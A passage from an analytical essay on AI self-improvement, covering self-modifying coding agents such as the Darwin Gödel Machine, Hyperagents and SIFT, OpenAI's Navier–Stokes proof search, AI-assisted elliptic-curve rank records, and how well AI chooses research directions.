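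Both reduced versions still used the benchmark, so neither comparison measures how much the benchmark contributed. The system also could not change its language model, its benchmark or its rule for choosing from the archive, which were protected levels in Yudkowsky's terms. Over the 80 rounds, the agent got better at using a language model whose own capability stayed the same.

### Improving the improver

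The Darwin Gödel Machine gets better at improving itself only because its task and its method of self-improvement require the same skill. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not become better at editing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on a fixed, human-written procedure to decide what each agent should improve next.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both restrictions. Their system combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. It roughly matched the Darwin Gödel Machine at programming. It did significantly better at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots, and the gains carried over to tasks not used in the search. Versions without self-modification or without the archive made little or no progress.

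In the most informative experiment, the system first improved itself on paper review and robotics, then had to produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. It did this well, and nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent rather than the task agent. Among other things, the system had given itself a permanent memory and a way to track how well its versions performed, which are useful in any subject.

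This comes closer to passing Sunehag's test than a rising benchmark score does, because a better way of making improvements carried over. But the test requires such gains to continue from one generation to the next, and *Hyperagents* says its results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. In its experiments, the language model and the tests stayed fixed, and in the main ones so did the rule for choosing from the archive.

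Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a series of better agents is not evidence that the system is getting better at making improvements. A fixed update strategy can produce the whole series, just as one unchanging method opened the combination lock.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) describes several other successors that change how the search chooses among candidates. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own, which favours agents that lead to better ones but would be missed on their own test scores. Group-Evolving Agents combines changes from different branches of the archive. The Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a reviewer that assesses each attempt before the full test, and it improves the reviewer along with the coding agents, so part of its selection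 mechanism is no longer a protected level.

### Ranking agents before testing them

Testing is the most expensive step in these searches. Fu and colleagues measured what each step costs for one new agent on Polyglot:

| Step | Cost | CPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the change | $0.12 | 0.19 |
| Comparing the new agent's code with that of ten others | $0.44 | 0.04 |
| Testing the agent on 50 tasks | $6.00 | 2.6 |

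Their system, SIFT, uses the middle step to decide which agents go on to the last one. It shows a second language model, the judge, the complete code of two agents and asks which is better. The judge never sees the tasks or the test results. SIFT then uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, to turn the wins and losses into a strength for each agent. In this model, an agent of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a ÷ (a + b), so an agent of strength 3 should win three-quarters of its comparisons with an agent of strength 1. SIFT combines this ranking with the test scores available so far, and keeps producing new agents while earlier tests are still running.

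With a small open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, SIFT raised the Polyglot score from 20.0% to 31.1% in under seven hours, using $34 and 224 CPU hours. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 27.1% with about ten times as many CPU hours, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 30.5% with 347. Polyglot has 225 tasks, so SIFT's lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is about one task, which is much less impressive than its saving in CPU hours.

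Runs with OpenAI's o3-mini help to show what the judge contributed:

| Search | Polyglot score |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14.2% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 80 rounds | 30.7% |
| SIFT without a judge | 29.8% |
| SIFT with a weaker judge (GPT-5 mini) | 31.6% |
| SIFT with a stronger judge (GPT-5.4) | 35.1% |

SIFT needed no more than 30 rounds, and it came close to the Darwin Gödel Machine even without a judge. This may be partly because it used a slightly stronger model to write the changes. Most of the time saved came from making changes and running tests in parallel. The judge mainly improved the final result, and the stronger judge helped much more than the weaker one. Three more runs with o3-mini scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. But the best judges were more capable than the models doing the tasks, so some of the improvement came from outside the loop.

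Fu and colleagues also ran SIFT on TerminalBench, a set of 89 long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The search used 50 of the tasks, and afterwards the team tested selected agents three times on all 89:

| Agent | Search score (out of 50) | Average on all 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 | 29.2% |
| The judge's favourite | 18 | 36.7% |
| Highest scorer in the search with a judge | 19 | 28.1% |
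| Highest scorer in the search without a judge | 19 | 29.2% |

Neither of the two highest scorers was better than the agent the search started with. Luck could easily explain their high scores. If 20 agents each had a 28% chance of solving any task, the best of them would solve about 20 out of 50. A search that keeps the top scorer will therefore often keep a lucky agent, and testing more agents increases how much luck raises the top score.

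The judge avoided this mistake by reading the code. The highest scorer's main addition was a routine for checking its own work, but it was off by default, so the judge concluded that it would probably do nothing in most runs. The judge also noticed that the agent's new command tool started afresh on every call, although it was described as remembering earlier ones. The agent that the judge preferred had a tool that did keep its state. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there was only one search of each kind, but the example shows how two imperfect selection methods can complement each other. The judge can be wrong about how code will perform, and a test result can be misleading because of luck, so the two methods are unlikely to make all the same mistakes.

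SIFT supports part of the strong reading of the search-space argument, because better selection made the search faster and more successful. However, people designed the judge and the ranking method. SIFT's agents rewrote their own code but did not improve the process that selected them.

### Do the gains survive new tests?

Farmer's experiment checked whether improvements found during a search still hold on cases that the search never used. A language model wrote programs for six simulated control tasks. Each search had ten generations of 50 attempts and kept the ten best programs. It scored every program on the same ten episodes, and when it had finished, Farmer tested the winner of each generation on 100 new ones. There were ten searches per task, and the table gives median scores on the new episodes:

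| Task | Winner of generation 1 | Winner of generation 10 | Searches that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 500 | 0 of 10 (already at the maximum) |
| Getting a car up a hill | −119 | −107 | 10 of 10 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −95 | −102 | 4 of 10 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −39 | 214 | 10 of 10 |
| Walking on two legs | −39 | −8 | 10 of 10 |
| Driving a racing car | 207 | 692 | 10 of 10 |

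The gains were real in four of the six tasks. In the arm task, scores rose during the search but fell on new episodes in six of the ten searches. The search may have selected programs that suited its ten episodes too closely, although a six-to-four split could also be due to chance.

In all six tasks, the median new program was also better in the last generation than in the first. The language model and the selection rule stayed the same, so the new programs probably improved because the model had better programs to build on. This resembles Arthur and Polak's circuits, where a useful new part made random combinations more likely to work. But Farmer did not run the system without its table of good programs, so the experiment can't confirm this explanation. The walking and racing programs also remained well short of their target scores of 300 and 900, and ten generations are too few to tell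 whether they would have reached them.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Two mathematical searches in 2026 used far more trials than any of these experiments. They also had an exact way to check the final answer, which most research lacks.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found its proof about fluid flow. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. They set a new internal model to work on all the problems still open. For Navier–Stokes, some groups of agents tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down.

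The researchers also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, or internal friction. To their surprise, nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later, they used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had received this help.

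The search therefore had an important stepping stone, a shared memory and several layers of selection. People chose the problems and decided where to concentrate the agents, and AI systems picked out ideas worth pursuing. Once the agents had a proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and to check it. On this account, Lean confirmed that the proof was correct but did not guide the agents towards it, so the AI systems must have been fairly good at recognising partial progress without an exact checker.

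The effect of the number of agents is harder to judge. The 10,000 agents used 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million each. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The share for Navier–Stokes would be about $6.5 million.

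OpenAI has not reported a run with 1,000 agents, or one with 10,000 copies of a weaker model, so we can't tell how much the number of agents contributed and how much the model's ability did. The Euler result suggests that ability mattered a great deal, since about a hundredth as many agents solved another famous problem.

The proof could also make later work easier. Sunehag mentions a paper from the following day that used a language model to study the Lean version and prove a further result. But he also cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who had argued a few days before OpenAI's announcement that solving such problems is mainly a way to develop understanding. Tao thought a solution from a closed system with enormous computing power would add almost nothing to mathematics. Whether that is true of this proof depends on how many reusable ideas it contains.

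### Ten billion billion curves

An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others. Most elliptic curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. In 2006 the mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28, and the record did not reach 29 until 2024.

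In August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Ava Howell, an engineer, announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days of each other. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that they used an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt, although both already knew the field well. Others have since used AI to find thousands more curves with these ranks.

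Such searches are practical because Elkies found a surface that slices into infinitely many elliptic curves, nearly all of which have a rank of at least 17. Someone searching these curves starts with 17 independent solutions and only has to look for curves with more. Elkies (2026), in *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I*, writes that, as far as he knows, every known curve of rank above 24 came from this surface until the summer of 2026.

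The rank-30 and rank-31 curves that Alpöge and Howell found do not lie on Elkies's surface. But according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, all the new records still use his technique of slicing a surface, and Samuel Li, a chip engineer and amateur number theorist, has found several other productive surfaces since August. AI has helped with the structure as well as the searching. Elkies announced his surface in 2006 but withheld its equation. As far as he knows, nobody reconstructed it until Michael Rubinstein did so in August 2026 with help from Claude and Grok. Elkies published the equation later that month.

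Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10^19 curves and found three with a rank of at least 32. That is one in about three billion billion, or roughly 62 bits of optimisation power, relative to the curves they chose to search. The figure would probably be much higher relative to all elliptic curves of similar size, and the difference would measure what Elkies's technique contributes.

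The checker is exact and anyone can use it. For example, the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* page lists 31 solutions for a rank-31 curve. To confirm the claimed rank, one puts each solution into the equation and calculates whether the solutions are independent. Professors, amateurs and AI companies can therefore compete without having to trust one another's judgement.

But the check gives little guidance about where to look next, because very similar equations can have very different ranks. The search resembles the machine with 40 switches and a single lamp in this respect, though the structure of the surfaces makes the search much easier. Within a surface, the searchers still depend heavily on testing many curves. By mid-November 2026, none had found a curve of rank above 32. Lewis Combes, who helped to find one of the three record curves, had half-expected some unpublished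 general method to produce a new record every week, but he told Quanta that there was "not even a hint" of anyone having one.

| | Navier–Stokes | High-rank curves |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | OpenAI's researchers | Mathematicians, long before AI joined the search |
| What made good candidates easier to find | The agents' own Euler solution and ideas shared between groups | Elkies's technique and several productive surfaces |
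| Volume | About 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens | About 10^19 curves |
| What the exact checker did | Verified the finished proof | Verified each record |
| Result | One proof | Three curves of rank at least 32, but no general method |

The model's judgement seems to have mattered more in the proof than in the search for curves. A proof needs many ideas to fit together, and partial results can show which of them are promising. In the search for curves, people supplied most of the structure, and computers could try an enormous number of candidates with little computation for each. Neither search shows that AI has become better at improving AI. Together they suggest that extra computing power helps far more when a model can learn from unsuccessful attempts.

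### Choosing what to work on

In all of these examples, people decided what counted as success. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to July 2026 and finds the same across the field. Nearly all of them study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, and very few study systems that can change both themselves and the standard by which they judge improvement.

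Chen and colleagues rank the possible standards by reliability, with proof checkers at the top and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. They observe that systems with more reliable standards have improved more. For example, they cite the finding that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and can make their answers worse by trying. A single person classified the papers, and the survey covers only published work, so it may miss the most advanced systems inside AI companies.

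They also divide setting a research direction into two problems. Researchers have to choose which ideas to test, and then tell whether an idea has worked. Better tests can help with the second problem, but a laboratory with a perfect test for training efficiency could still spend a year on a method that saves 1% because nobody thought of one that saves 50%. The survey adopts Anthropic's view that AI has become very good at carrying out research but is still limited by how well it chooses which problems matter.

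SIFT provides newer evidence on a narrow form of this judgement. In its TerminalBench run, 20 agents took the full test. The strongest judge's top five included four of the five that performed best, whereas a random five would include 1.25 on average. A weaker judge found three of the five, but its ordering within its top five was no better than chance. AI can therefore help to decide which experiments are worth running, at least when all the candidates are changes to the same program and the goal is clear.

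The paper-review task in *Hyperagents* is closer to ordinary research judgement. AI systems became better at predicting whether a paper would be accepted. But the papers were already finished, and the predictions were scored against earlier decisions by human reviewers. A system could do well by learning those reviewers' preferences, including their tendency to overlook unusual ideas.

The Navier–Stokes project shows how people and AI currently share the work at a leading company. The agents devised the proof, while OpenAI's researchers chose the list of problems, saw why the Euler result mattered and reassigned the agents. The model might have chosen well too, but OpenAI did not describe giving it the choice. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed doesn't show whether a model could choose well, because it concerns well-defined tasks.

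A direct test would give AI systems and experienced researchers equal budgets, let each choose their own projects, and later compare how useful the results were to other people. It would be slow and expensive, because some of the best research directions look unpromising for years. By the time it finished, the AI systems would probably be several generations out of date.
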